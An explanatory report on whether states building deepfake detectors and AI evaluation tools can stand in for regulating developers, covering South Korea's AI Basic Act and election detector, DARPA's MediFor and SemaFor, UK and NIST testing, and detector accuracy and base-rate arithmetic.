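# State-built AI detection and evaluation tools as an alternative to regulating developers

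## What does it mean for a state to build AI tools instead of regulating?

Governments respond to the risks of artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They make rules for the companies that develop AI systems, or they acquire technical tools of their own to find out what an AI system has produced or can do. Deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to pass for real, illustrate the difference. A government worried about fake videos of election candidates can train software to spot them, or it can require the companies whose systems generate such videos to label them.

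South Korea began regulating AI businesses and announced its own detection software within two months. Since January 22, 2026, its AI Basic Act has required businesses that offer generative AI to label its output as AI-generated. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, viewers of a realistic fake video must be able to see the label throughout playback, though artistic works get some leeway. In March 2026, the interior ministry and the National Forensic Service announced the detection software for the local elections of June 3. The ministry's reason, according to Ahn (2026) in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*, was that the authorities had found 388 illegal AI and deepfake election items online around the 2024 general election and 10,510 around the presidential election a year later.

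These two measures reach different people. Officials can run a detector on any file they hold, regardless of who made it or with what system, while the labelling duty binds only AI businesses. A YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, counts as a user and has no duty under the Act, and Shin & Kim add that the authorities have no legal basis for penalising anyone outside the industry who removes a label. But a company that complies will label every video it generates, so officials don't have to look for them. To use a detector, officials must first obtain the file, which an election official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) conceded is hard when people share a video in closed group chats. "Instead of regulating" is therefore a doubtful description of what South Korea has done, and of what most other countries with such tools have done.

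### Detectors and evaluations

There are two kinds of state tools for AI. The first is the detector, software that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic or manipulated. The Korean forensic service had one before the election model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfakes Tracked by AI... Government Develops Analysis Model*, this earlier detector gives the probability that a suspicious file is synthetic and estimates how the degree of manipulation varies over the recording. DW reported that the Korean police trained a separate program on 5.2 million pieces of data.

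The United States started earlier, in 2016, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, opened its Media Forensics programme (MediFor). The programme aimed to build what DARPA's *Media Forensics* calls an "end-to-end" platform for judging the integrity of images and video. Its successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024. Besides detection, it worked on what DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* calls attribution (whether an item comes from a particular person or organisation) and characterisation (whether someone made it for malicious purposes).

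An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A typical evaluation tests whether a model could help a novice break into a computer network. Much of this work takes place in AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, also writes evaluation software and gives it away. This software, Inspect, is a library that testers can use to score a model on particular abilities, such as its knowledge, reasoning or capacity to act autonomously, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024).

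Detection and evaluation tools differ most in when they can be used. A detector can only be used after someone has made a fake, and officials often see the file only once it is circulating. An evaluation can take place before a model is released, while the developer can still fix it or hold it back, but testers then need the developer to give them access. They don't need permission to test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but by then the model has already been released.

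The vocabulary is a little misleading. In early 2026 the Home Office and several other British bodies launched a "deepfake detection evaluation framework", which the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* presents as a way to compare detection tools on problems such as fraud, impersonation and non-consensual sexual images. The framework evaluates detectors, so officials will learn where detection software fails but nothing directly about the models that generate the fakes.

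### How a government obtains a tool

A government can write the software itself, as the British institute did with Inspect. This requires the government to employ engineers, and it keeps knowledge of how the tool works within the state.

DARPA mostly funds others to do research. *DARPA Names Research Teams to Develop Manipulated Media Detection Tools* (Edwards, 2021) reported that, for SemaFor, the agency chose Kitware, SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, Berkeley, to lead the teams developing algorithms, and assigned the prototype to a laboratory of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Funding research this way leaves the agency with results that it still has to find someone to use. After SemaFor closed, DARPA was moving the programme's technologies into other parts of government and working with companies to commercialise them, according to its *Furthering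 deepfake defenses* (2025).

The most direct way for a state to get these tools is to buy them. The US Defense Department gave Hive, an AI company in San Francisco, $2.4 million over two years to detect deepfakes in video, images and audio (Biometric Update, *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*). The buyer avoids years of research, but presumably depends on the vendor to retrain the product whenever a new generator appears, which matters more in this field than in most.

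Finally, a government can run a competition. The Korean election software grew out of a contest in December 2025 that drew 268 teams and 1,077 people, and the organisers planned to pass the five best models to the National Election Commission, according to Say Hi Korean's *정부, ‘AI 딥페이크 탐지 기술’ 6월 지방선거 도입* (2026). Britain's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which the government funded and Microsoft hosted in early 2026, instead helped officials assess existing suppliers. More than 350 participants spent four days sorting real, fake and partly manipulated material under time pressure.

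Few tools have a single origin. The Korean ministry and the forensic service jointly developed their model from the results of the contest. DARPA added an open competition, AI FORCE, to SemaFor, and in 2025 passed its management to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes.

### What a government can require of developers

Regulations vary at least as much as state-built tools do. A labelling rule requires a company to mark its output. A disclosure rule requires it to share information about its product. The Korean Act, for example, requires a business to notify users in advance that a service runs on generative AI. Other disclosure rules could require a developer to report to the government.

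Testing rules go further into the development process. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary for American exporters, lists duties to identify, assess and mitigate risks for very large systems. One criterion is that training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Such a rule leaves open whether the developer or a state institute runs the tests. If a state institute runs them, its testing tools are part of how the rule is applied.

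A ban forbids a kind of product outright. Britain, for example, intends to make it a crime to design or supply "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Licensing requires developers to get an authority's approval before they release any model in a whole class, or perhaps before they even train one.

Some AI rules apply to people other than developers. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* lists the planned ban on nudification tools alongside a new offence of creating or requesting intimate deepfakes of adults without consent, and duties for online platforms to act against such images. Only the ban applies to whoever builds the software, since the offence covers the person who makes or requests the image and the duties cover the platforms that host it. A government can therefore regulate a great deal without regulating developers,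 and its detectors may support those other laws. The Korean Act makes the distinction between developers and other companies less clear, because its "AI business operators" include companies that only build services on someone else's model.

A law may be passed but not yet fully enforced. The Korean science ministry is delaying most investigations and fines under the Act for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration.

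### The resources behind tools and rules

Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration at Oxford, devised a classification that helps to show what a government commits when it chooses a tool or a rule. Hood (1983), in *Tools of Government*, looked past the names of programmes to the basic resources on which a government can draw, and he later revised the scheme with Helen Margetts (Hood and Margetts (2007), in *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age*). There are four, and the blog ICTlogy (2007) recorded Margetts's definitions of them at a lecture:

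- Nodality, or information: a position at the centre of social and informational networks.
- Authority: the legal or official power to demand, forbid, guarantee or adjudicate.
- Treasure, or money: a stock of funds or of goods that the government can exchange.
- Organisation: people with skills, together with buildings, computers and equipment, and so the ability to act directly.

A labelling duty relies on authority. Parliament imposes it, and companies bear most of the cost of compliance. A detector relies on organisation if civil servants write it and on treasure if they buy it. An AI institute that publishes its test results, hoping companies and customers will notice, relies on nodality. A state with little legal power over a foreign developer may still have money and engineers, which is one reason tools can appeal to states that cannot impose rules. It is also common for a state to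 have the legal power but lack the engineers. It can pass a law without employing anyone who understands machine learning, although it probably needs such people to enforce the law well.

Hood also separated the instruments a government uses to act on the world from those it uses to gather information. He and Margetts call the first "effectors" and the second "detectors", a much broader use of the word than in deepfake research. A legal duty to report and a test suite are both detectors in this sense, though the duty gets information through authority and the test suite through organisation. Most of the tools governments have built for AI are detectors. Election officials who learn that a video is fake still have to warn voters, order a platform to remove the video, or send the police, and ordering the removal requires a law. So a state-built tool can plausibly replace the part of a rule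 that gathers information, but replacing the part that changes what people do is much harder.

Some scholars doubt that the four categories are so distinct. *All tools are informational now* (2022), a chapter first printed in 2014, accepts the value of such schemes but argues that every instrument depends on communication. A law works only if its targets hear of it, and a tax only if people know the new rate. On this view, the instruments may differ less than they seem to. This applies to AI too, since a detector does no good unless voters believe its results. But the objection doesn't address what a government must have before it can use an instrument, and communication alone cannot produce a working detector.

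The age of Hood's scheme is a lesser worry. In *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers* (2007), a review of the field, Hood argued that categories that don't depend on technology become more necessary for comparison as technology changes. He was defending his own scheme, but comparing detection software with a labelling law does require terms that aren't specific to either.

### Replace, precede or support

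A tool can stand in three relations to a rule.

A tool *replaces* a rule if it achieves the rule's purpose well enough that the government can do without the rule. Detection would replace labelling if officials and platforms could find and deal with harmful fakes so reliably that labels made no difference. People who run or promote these tools rarely promise this. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called detection "only part of the solution" in an announcement promoting the government's work on it. Matt Turek, who managed programmes at DARPA, compared detection tools to spam filters and said that "we also need policy approaches", according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. Both had strong reasons to promote the tools, which makes their caution more credible, although it is not evidence of how well the tools perform.

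A tool *precedes* the rule if the rule cannot work until the tool exists. The British framework for comparing detectors is meant to be such a tool. The government wants to use it to set expectations for industry, which it could hardly do without knowing what detectors can achieve. The Korean labelling rules offer a smaller example. For ordinary AI output, though not for deepfakes, a company may use a hidden machine-readable mark as long as it also notifies the user once. The mark is useless to anyone without the software to read it.

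A tool *supports* the rule if it helps officials enforce it. South Korea's election commission has a 440-member team for false information and defamation. The commission uses a detector named Aegis because many generated videos are hard to tell from real footage by eye, an official told Korea JoongAng Daily. It could enforce election law without Aegis, but less effectively.

One way to tell the three relations apart is to imagine removing the rule or the tool. The tool replaces the rule if the government could repeal the rule without the harm increasing. It precedes the rule if nobody could write or apply the rule without it, and supports the rule if enforcement without it would only be slower or less accurate. The same software may relate differently to different laws. A government may also announce a tool so that it can put off a rule, when the tool does little of what the rule would do.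 This fits none of the three relations. In a press release it looks the same as replacement, and outsiders can tell the difference only from how well the tool performs.

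## How do deepfake detectors work, and how accurate are they?

Most deepfake detectors are themselves AI systems. Developers train them on files known to be genuine or fake, and officials then run them on files whose origin is unknown. The reliability of the results depends on the software, how closely the new files resemble the training files, and how many of the new files are fake.

### From training data to verdict

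Developers of a detector first collect examples labelled as genuine or fake. For video, they most often use FaceForensics++, a public collection of 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 fakes, according to *Deepfake Detection Across Image, Video, and Audio*, a June 2026 review by Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues in Artificial Intelligence Review. During training, developers give the labelled examples to an algorithm, which adjusts the detector's internal parameters until fakes tend to get high scores and genuine files low ones. They usually don't give it a rule for telling the two groups apart.

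A detector can learn to rely on any consistent difference between the real and fake examples in its training data, even an irrelevant one. The ZDNet Korea article *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'...보안 판 새로 짜야* (박, 2026) describes an experiment with voice detectors in which only the synthetic voices in the training data carried a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies AI output. The detectors came to rely on the watermark, so they missed synthetic voices without it and flagged human voices that the researchers had watermarked.

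A detector's accuracy also depends on the mix of fake and genuine files in its training data. Most collections contain many more fakes than genuine files. Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity videos, has 5,639 fakes and 590 genuine videos. Nguyen-Le and colleagues warn that detectors trained on such data are biased towards labelling files as fake, which produces too many false alarms when most files are genuine.

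The traces a detector looks for depend on how the fake was made. Many image generators build a picture by enlarging a coarser one, which tends to leave a faint checkerboard pattern. Software can find this pattern by breaking the image down into frequencies, the fine and coarse repeating patterns that make it up. Detectors can also use pixel statistics, because genuine photographs have characteristic noise and their brightness and colour vary together in ways that generators reproduce imperfectly. A face swap can leave traces at the boundary of the inserted face, so some detectors compare the face with its surroundings. Others map the pixels that appear altered, which makes the result easier for an examiner to check.

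Deepfake videos also have errors that develop over time, such as flickering or unnatural head movements. The simplest video detectors miss these because they score every frame as a separate image and average the scores or take a majority vote. In deepfake audio, the traces include odd pauses, a pitch that is too regular, and distortions at high frequencies that people cannot hear. A detector that processes both video and audio can also check whether the speaker's lips match the words. But recording and encoding faults often put genuine videos out of sync by a few frames, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of a deepfake.

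The detector reduces all of this to a score, for example a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to set a threshold above which a file counts as fake. The meaning of the score differs between products. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, had to convert scores from the free online classifier Bitmind before comparing them with those from two others, DecopyAI and FaceOnLive. Those two give the probability that an image is fake, whereas Bitmind gives the certainty of its own verdict, so a Bitmind score of 95% can mean that the image is almost certainly genuine.

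### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of fakes that a detector flags as fake. Specificity is the share of genuine files that it passes as genuine. Moving the threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other. Suppose that a detector gives three fake clips scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine clips scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The results then depend on the threshold as follows:

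| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 83% |

Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector labels correctly. It is 83% at both the lowest and the highest threshold, but the one mistake is a false alarm at the lowest and a missed fake at the highest. A buyer told only that a detector is "83% accurate" cannot tell which kind of mistake to expect. Accuracy also depends on the mix of files. If 1% of clips are fake, a program that labels every clip real is 99% accurate even though it detects no fakes.

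Researchers often prefer measures that do not depend on one chosen threshold. The most common is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. The six clips above form nine pairs of one fake and one genuine clip. The fake scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

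For audio, researchers mostly report the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine files it wrongly flags. In the example, both shares are 33% at a threshold of 0.5. A lower rate is better, and 50% is again no better than guessing.

Both measures are convenient for ranking detectors in a laboratory, but an election office has to use one threshold and needs to know the detector's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

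### Why the share of fakes matters

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 92% each. (92% is the figure commonly cited for a state-built detector in South Korea.) One office uses it to screen 10,000 social media clips, of which 1% are fake. Another uses it on 1,000 disputed clips, of which half are fake.

| | 10,000 clips, 1% fake | 1,000 clips, half fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 92 | 460 |
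| Fakes missed | 8 | 40 |
| Genuine clips flagged | 792 | 40 |
| Genuine clips passed | 9,108 | 460 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 92% |

The detector is equally good in both offices. What differs is the base rate, the share of fakes among all the files that the detector is given. In general, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × base rate ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

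The detector flags 92% of fakes and 8% of genuine clips, so a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 11.5 (92 divided by 8). In the screening office, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 9, so a flagged clip is still probably genuine. In the other office, they rise from even to 11.5 to 1.

Mass screening requires much higher specificity than casework does. For 92% of the flags to be right in the screening office, the detector could wrongly flag only 8 of the 9,900 genuine clips, a specificity of about 99.9%. The true base rate on a large platform may be well below 1%, though nobody seems to know it. The UK government estimates that people shared 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023, but the base rate also depends on the number of genuine files they shared, which must be far larger.

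Screening is still useful as a first filter. In the example, it narrows 10,000 clips to the 884 that human reviewers must check, and misses only 8 fakes. It becomes a problem when a platform removes flagged clips automatically, or an election authority publicly calls them fake, because about nine in ten are genuine.

A forensic laboratory is in a better position because the police usually send it recordings that someone doubts or disputes, so fakes should be much more common among its files than among uploads in general. Its examiners also have time to look at other evidence, such as the original file or the account that posted it. They still cannot tell a court that a flagged recording is 92% likely to be fake, since that probability depends on how strong the suspicion was beforehand. They should also be careful with negative results, because 40 of the 500 disputed clips that the detector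 passes are fake (8%), compared with 8 of the 9,116 it passes in the screening office (less than 0.1%).

Detectors that share training data probably share weaknesses, so running two of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two flags would multiply the odds that a clip is fake by about 132, and 57% of the clips flagged twice would be fake even if only 1% of all clips were.

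### Performance on unfamiliar files

These calculations assume that both rates stay at 92% wherever the clips come from. In practice, detectors do worse on files that differ from their training data.

The most extensive evidence comes from the review by Nguyen-Le and colleagues, which evaluated 50 detection methods on ten collections. In one experiment, they took 33 methods designed specifically to cope with unfamiliar data. They trained the image and video detectors on FaceForensics++, then tested them on that collection and five others. On FaceForensics++, all but one of these detectors got more than 90% of the files right. On the other collections, their accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%. The review's conclusion puts the typical drop in accuracy at 15–20%, although, as 박 points out, the published version also gives 10–15%.

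A drop this large has serious consequences when fakes are rare. If both rates of the detector in the earlier example fell from 92% to 75%, only 3% of the flags in the screening office would be correct. Among the disputed clips, 75% of the flags would still be correct.

The losses were larger for eight popular image and video detectors that the team re-tested. Their AUC was 94% to 99% on FaceForensics++, but only 50% to 84% on Celeb-DF. Celeb-DF dates from 2020, so the detectors had trouble even with fakes that were years old. Several also did worse than their inventors had reported. SRM, for example, had an AUC of 56% on Celeb-DF instead of the published 79%. Differences in how the two teams prepared the data and trained the detector may explain part of this gap, but a government that relies on a published figure also risks getting a less accurate detector than it expected.

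Sometimes a detector is inaccurate mainly because its threshold is wrong. On one unfamiliar collection, a detector called UCF had an AUC of 77% but an accuracy of only 51%. It still tended to score fakes higher than genuine videos, but its threshold was apparently wrong for the new files. An agency could correct this by resetting the threshold, as the review recommends, if it has enough local files whose origin it knows.

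Audio detectors varied even more. AASIST's equal error rate rose from under 1% on its home collection to 56% on the In-the-Wild collection, which is worse than guessing. SSL's rose only from 2.7% to 5.3%. A large loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, but a buyer can't tell from the scores on the home collection which detector will avoid it.

Language is a particular concern for a country like South Korea, since much of the training data for audio is in English. Han Jong-ki, a professor at Sejong University, told ZDNet Korea that accuracy had fallen to between 34.78% and 53.28% on Korean speech with added noise. Another detector, which first processed the sound with a speech-recognition model trained only on English, wrongly flagged 93.47% of genuine voices. Even if such a detector caught every fake, and half of all recordings were fake, only about 52% of its flags would be right. The article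 doesn't give the size of the test or name the detectors, so these numbers are better evidence that a detector can fail badly in another language than of how often this happens. Han concluded that the country needs a dataset of fake Korean voices.

Most of this research tests detectors in laboratories. Rettinger and colleagues instead had two professional investigators test six free online tools that police officers and journalists can use. Three were "forensic platforms", which display noise, compression and other properties of an image and leave the verdict to the user. The investigators used these on 100 images, 63 of them fake. The other three, DecopyAI, FaceOnLive and Bitmind, are AI classifiers that give their own verdict. The investigators ran these on 150 images, 90 of them fake. Before the classifiers were run, one investigator sorted the same 150 images by eye, using only zoom and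 without knowing which were fake.

The last column of this table is calculated from the test results and shows what the same rates would produce in a screening task.

| Tool or person | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Share of flags that would be right if 1% of files were fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically (platform) | 83% | 70% | 78% | 3% |
| FotoForensics (platform) | 84% | 57% | 74% | 2% |
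| InVID & WeVerify (platform) | 87% | 38% | 69% | 1% |
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 70% | 92% | 79% | 8% |
| Bitmind (classifier) | 52% | 92% | 68% | 6% |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 48% | 93% | 66% | 6% |
| Investigator, by eye | 94% | 93% | 94% | 12% |

Forensically and FaceOnLive have almost the same accuracy, but investigators using Forensically doubted 30% of the genuine images, while FaceOnLive missed 30% of the fakes. However, the two groups of tools were tested on different images, and the genuine images for the platforms included edited photographs. This probably lowered the platforms' specificity, because they respond to routine editing and compression.

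The classifiers' results also depended heavily on the generator. DecopyAI caught all ten images from StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2. All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that produces talking avatars. Ten images are too few to show that these tools never catch a HeyGen fake, since a tool that catches one in ten would miss all ten about a third of the time. But the fact that three independent products failed on the same service suggests that adding a second detector may not make up for the first one's gaps. The confidence scores were not a reliable guide to errors either, because they could remain high when the verdict was wrong.

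The investigator's lead over the software is impressive, but it comes from one experienced person judging 150 still images. The investigator noticed mismatched eyes, badly drawn teeth, and weapons with missing parts, without depending on technical analysis. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time, and when they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83–89% of cases. In a later version of the study, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend using the tools for early sorting and having people review the disagreements, and they advise against treating the results as evidence on their own. If only 1% of images were fake, most of the images that even this investigator flagged would be real, so adding such a reviewer does not by itself make mass screening reliable.

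Detectors also do worse on material from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so a detector that started near 100% and lost half would do little better than chance. Commercial products seem to do better. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a benchmark of political deepfakes, four commercial tools had an AUC above 90% on images, but most still had a false acceptance rate above 10%.

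Both newer generators and routine processing of files make detectors less accurate. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* tested detectors on more than 500,000 images from recent generators, and fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%. Ordinary compression or image enhancement reduced performance significantly, and WhatsApp, YouTube and similar services compress almost everything that users upload. The traces described earlier are often faint, and compression can erase them from a fake or add similar ones to a genuine file.

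The benchmarks may also measure the wrong skill. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* proposes checking this by adding only a very simple classifier to an unchanged general-purpose AI model with no forensic training. If this combination does nearly as well as a specialised detector, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a detector can find traces of forgery.

Some people also alter fakes deliberately to get them past a detector. Nguyen-Le and colleagues report experiments in which attackers with full knowledge of an undefended detector succeeded in 81–96% of attempts. Without direct access to the detector, attackers succeeded in 34% of attempts in the one case tested. Training the detector on such altered files helps a great deal, but no single defence worked against every type of attack. If a government published the software for its own detector, outsiders could check it,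 but forgers would also gain the knowledge that makes evasion easiest.

### How governments test detectors

A government that wants reliable figures can run its own tests. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, does this work. On the page for its evaluation "GenAI: Deepfakes 2026", NIST's *GenAI* programme reports that detectors' performance drops by 45–50% between academic tests and operational use. This figure is the reason for the new evaluation and comes from earlier research, probably *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, whose results fall in the same range.

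NIST's test material starts from realistic AI-generated faces that belong to no real person. The testers swap faces and bodies or change the context of the image. They also alter some images to mislead detectors while keeping them realistic to people. This material should be much harder for detectors than the older academic collections. But testers can use fake faces only to measure sensitivity, the share of fakes that a detector catches. To measure how often it flags genuine photographs, they also need genuine photographs, ideally of the kind that the user will submit.

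Under a related NIST project, *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, examiners would learn to test detectors themselves, using files that resemble their own cases, such as low-quality surveillance footage or clips that a social network has compressed. The draft approach is to train detectors on older fakes and test them on both older and newer ones, which shows how much performance falls with a new generator. Examiners would repeat the tests periodically and after every software update. NIST is also preparing a "Deepfake Challenge Kit" with sample files, scoring software and a technical guide, so that laboratories can learn to build their own test sets.

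This approach suits the problem well, since no national benchmark can represent every laboratory's files. But it would be demanding for small laboratories, which would have to collect reliable examples and keep them up to date. The guidance also relies on ROC curves and the AUC. An examiner can read the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at a given threshold from the curve, but not from the AUC, so a laboratory that reports only the AUC would leave out what a court most needs to know. The benchmark would also be voluntary, so examiners could still buy a detector without testing it, although the US government's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST consider developing the project into a formal guideline.

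The Home Office is working with other departments and the Alan Turing Institute on the British framework for comparing detectors. The results, which are to form the basis of standards for industry, were not yet available in February 2026. The government also tested detection in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which combined benchmark tests with a live event in January 2026, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. The live event's scenarios included identifying victims, protecting elections and spotting fraudulent documents.

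A single pass mark is unlikely to suit all these uses. Police searching seized images for a victim can tolerate many false alarms if they miss nothing. A platform that checks every upload needs a specificity far above 92%, but can perhaps accept missing some fakes. A useful standard would therefore set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity in each use, state which generators and file quality the test covered, and give the results an expiry date. Software tests cannot settle which mistakes are acceptable, so the government would have to decide that when it writes the standard.

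## What did DARPA's MediFor and SemaFor programmes achieve?

DARPA funded research on detecting fakes from the start of MediFor in 2016 to the end of SemaFor in September 2024. The two programmes produced a great deal of detection software, large test datasets, and research teams that still work on the problem. There is much less public evidence that any agency relies on the software, and in 2025 three of SemaFor's detectors did very badly on political fakes from social media.

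### MediFor: many detectors, one score

Before MediFor, according to DARPA, forensic tools covered only some aspects of authentication and couldn't handle large numbers of files. The programme's researchers looked for evidence of three kinds of integrity, as listed by GovCIO Media: digital, physical and semantic. Digital integrity concerns the pixels and the file. For instance, each camera sensor adds its own slight noise pattern, so a region pasted from another camera's photograph can stand out. Physical integrity concerns the scene, where a pasted face may be lit from the wrong side. Semantic integrity concerns whether the picture fits other information about the event, such as the weather that day.

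None of these checks works on every file. A check on how light falls on a face, for example, only works if the photograph shows a face. MediFor's researchers therefore also wrote fusion algorithms, which combine the results of all the detectors into one integrity score per file. Analysts can then start with the lowest-scoring files and check as many as they have time for. Ranking suits detectors that raise many false alarms, because nobody has to declare a file fake based on its score alone.

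The programme also built models of how particular public figures, such as the US president, move their heads and facial muscles. Software could compare a suspicious video with the model of the real person. This method protects only people for whom someone has built a model.

### How well MediFor's detectors worked

NIST evaluated the detectors every year from 2017 to 2020. To score them, the evaluators had to know exactly what edits each picture contained, which is nearly impossible to work out afterwards. *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the people who made the fakes therefore used software that logged every edit. A typical fake went through about four edits, chosen from some 70 kinds. Testing every possible sequence would have taken about 6 billion images, so NIST settled for 20,000 images and between 2,000 and 2,500 videos in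 the final round.

The best detectors in that round had these results:

| Material | AUC | Fakes caught when 5% of genuine files raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 81% | 44% |
| Videos without metadata | 92% | 27% |
| Videos with metadata | 99% | 94% |

The middle row shows how misleading an AUC can be. If analysts used the detector at this setting on 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, it would flag 522 videos, of which only 27 would be fake. With metadata, the technical information that a camera or editing program writes into a file, it would flag 589, of which 94 would be fake. But social networks often remove or rewrite the metadata of uploaded videos, so the last row applies mainly to original files, such as those on a phone that the police have seized.

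The detectors were much worse at finding which part of a file someone had altered. NIST scored this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation between the detector's answer and the truth. The best scores were 0.25 for images and 0.003 for finding the altered stretch of a video. Of 24 kinds of image edit, the hardest to locate was a region filled in by a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading type of AI image generator at the time. This was an early sign that detectors would struggle with AI-generated edits, as MediFor's test files consisted largely of conventional edits such as pasting, cropping and blurring.

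These results are for individual detectors, and the fused scores may have been better. Even so, at its final evaluation MediFor was far from being able to screen social media on its own.

NIST then opened the tests to teams worldwide, without funding them, through its *Open Media Forensics Challenge*. NIST (2021) reported that the best public team scored only 0.055 at locating edits in images, compared with 0.224 in MediFor's 2019 round. Publishing the test files evidently did not give public teams the skills of the teams DARPA had funded. NIST has since closed the challenge.

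### SemaFor: who made it, and why

MediFor mostly dealt with single images and videos. With SemaFor, DARPA turned to whole news stories and social media posts, in which text, pictures and sound can contradict each other. Matt Turek, SemaFor's first manager, gave prospective bidders an invented example in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019). A news agency's story under Bob Smith's name describes a vast, violent group protesting at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day, but in the accompanying recording a speaker welcomes people on a beautiful spring day and the audience cheers.

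SemaFor's three kinds of software would treat the story as follows:

- Detection compares the parts. All of them fit a protest, but only the text supports the word "violent".
- Attribution compares the story with earlier work by the same author and agency. Smith covers technology, the vocabulary suggests another writer, and the agency uses pictures differently, so the byline is probably false.
- Characterisation judges the intent. Here it would be malicious, because the story contains many contradictions, adds an unsupported accusation and borrows the name of a credible agency.

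The other tasks are more speculative than detection, because a technology reporter may well cover a protest once, and a careless journalist can produce the same contradictions as a propagandist. The results could help an analyst decide what to read first, but they would be weak grounds for accusing anyone.

DARPA's first-phase target was for detectors to catch 80% of fakes, with false alarms on 10% of genuine items. By the last phase, they were to catch 90%, with false alarms on 5%. The briefing put people's detection rate for deepfakes at 60%. If 1% of items were fake, only 15% of the items flagged by a detector that met the final target would actually be fake, so DARPA was evidently planning for analysts to check the results, not for automatic removal.

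DARPA planned a SemaFor evaluation every eight months and barred the evaluator from also building detectors. However, no SemaFor results comparable to NIST's MediFor results seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the teams met their targets.

Besides the four detection teams and Lockheed Martin, which built the prototype, DARPA (2021) named five organisations to study threats and devise challenges: Accenture Federal Services, Google with its reseller Carahsoft, New York University, NVIDIA, and Systems & Technology Research. PAR Government Systems would supply data and run the evaluations. ExecutiveBiz reported that DARPA had received 37 bids, and put SRI International's contract at up to $11 million over four years and PAR's at $11.9 million. These are two of eleven lead organisations, so the whole programme must have cost considerably more. DARPA (2019) refused to tell bidders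 how it would divide the budget among the programme's parts.

### Does the defender need only one mistake?

SemaFor relied on the errors of meaning that AI generators made, such as giving a face mismatched earrings. DARPA's *SemaFor* argues that with detectors for enough such errors, forgers would have to get every detail right, while defenders would need to find only one or a very few mistakes.

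This argument depends on how often generators get details wrong. In a hypothetical example, software checks 20 details of each file and notices every error. If a generator gets each detail wrong in 10% of its fakes, and the errors are independent, the software catches 88% of the fakes. If a better generator gets each detail wrong in only 1% of its fakes, the software catches 18%.

The same arithmetic counts against the defender on genuine files. If each check raises a false alarm on 1% of them, 18% of genuine files will fail at least one of the 20 checks. The software would then flag genuine files as often as the better generator's fakes, making it useless against that generator. Such false alarms are hard to avoid because genuine files can contain the same oddities as fakes, such as mismatched earrings. Turek recognised part of the problem in his briefing, where he asked bidders how they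 would handle software that misreads a picture or a text and so finds contradictions that aren't there.

Generators have since improved a great deal. In *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026), Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, several of whom work for former SemaFor contractors, acknowledge that new generators increasingly defeat "traditional semantic inconsistency markers". Viewers in a test reported in *SynthForensics* (2026) flagged recent AI-generated videos of people as fake only 31% to 45% of the time. The rate was about the same whether the researchers paired these videos with other synthetic ones or with genuine footage. These results suggest that obvious mistakes have become rare, though they don't measure what software can find.

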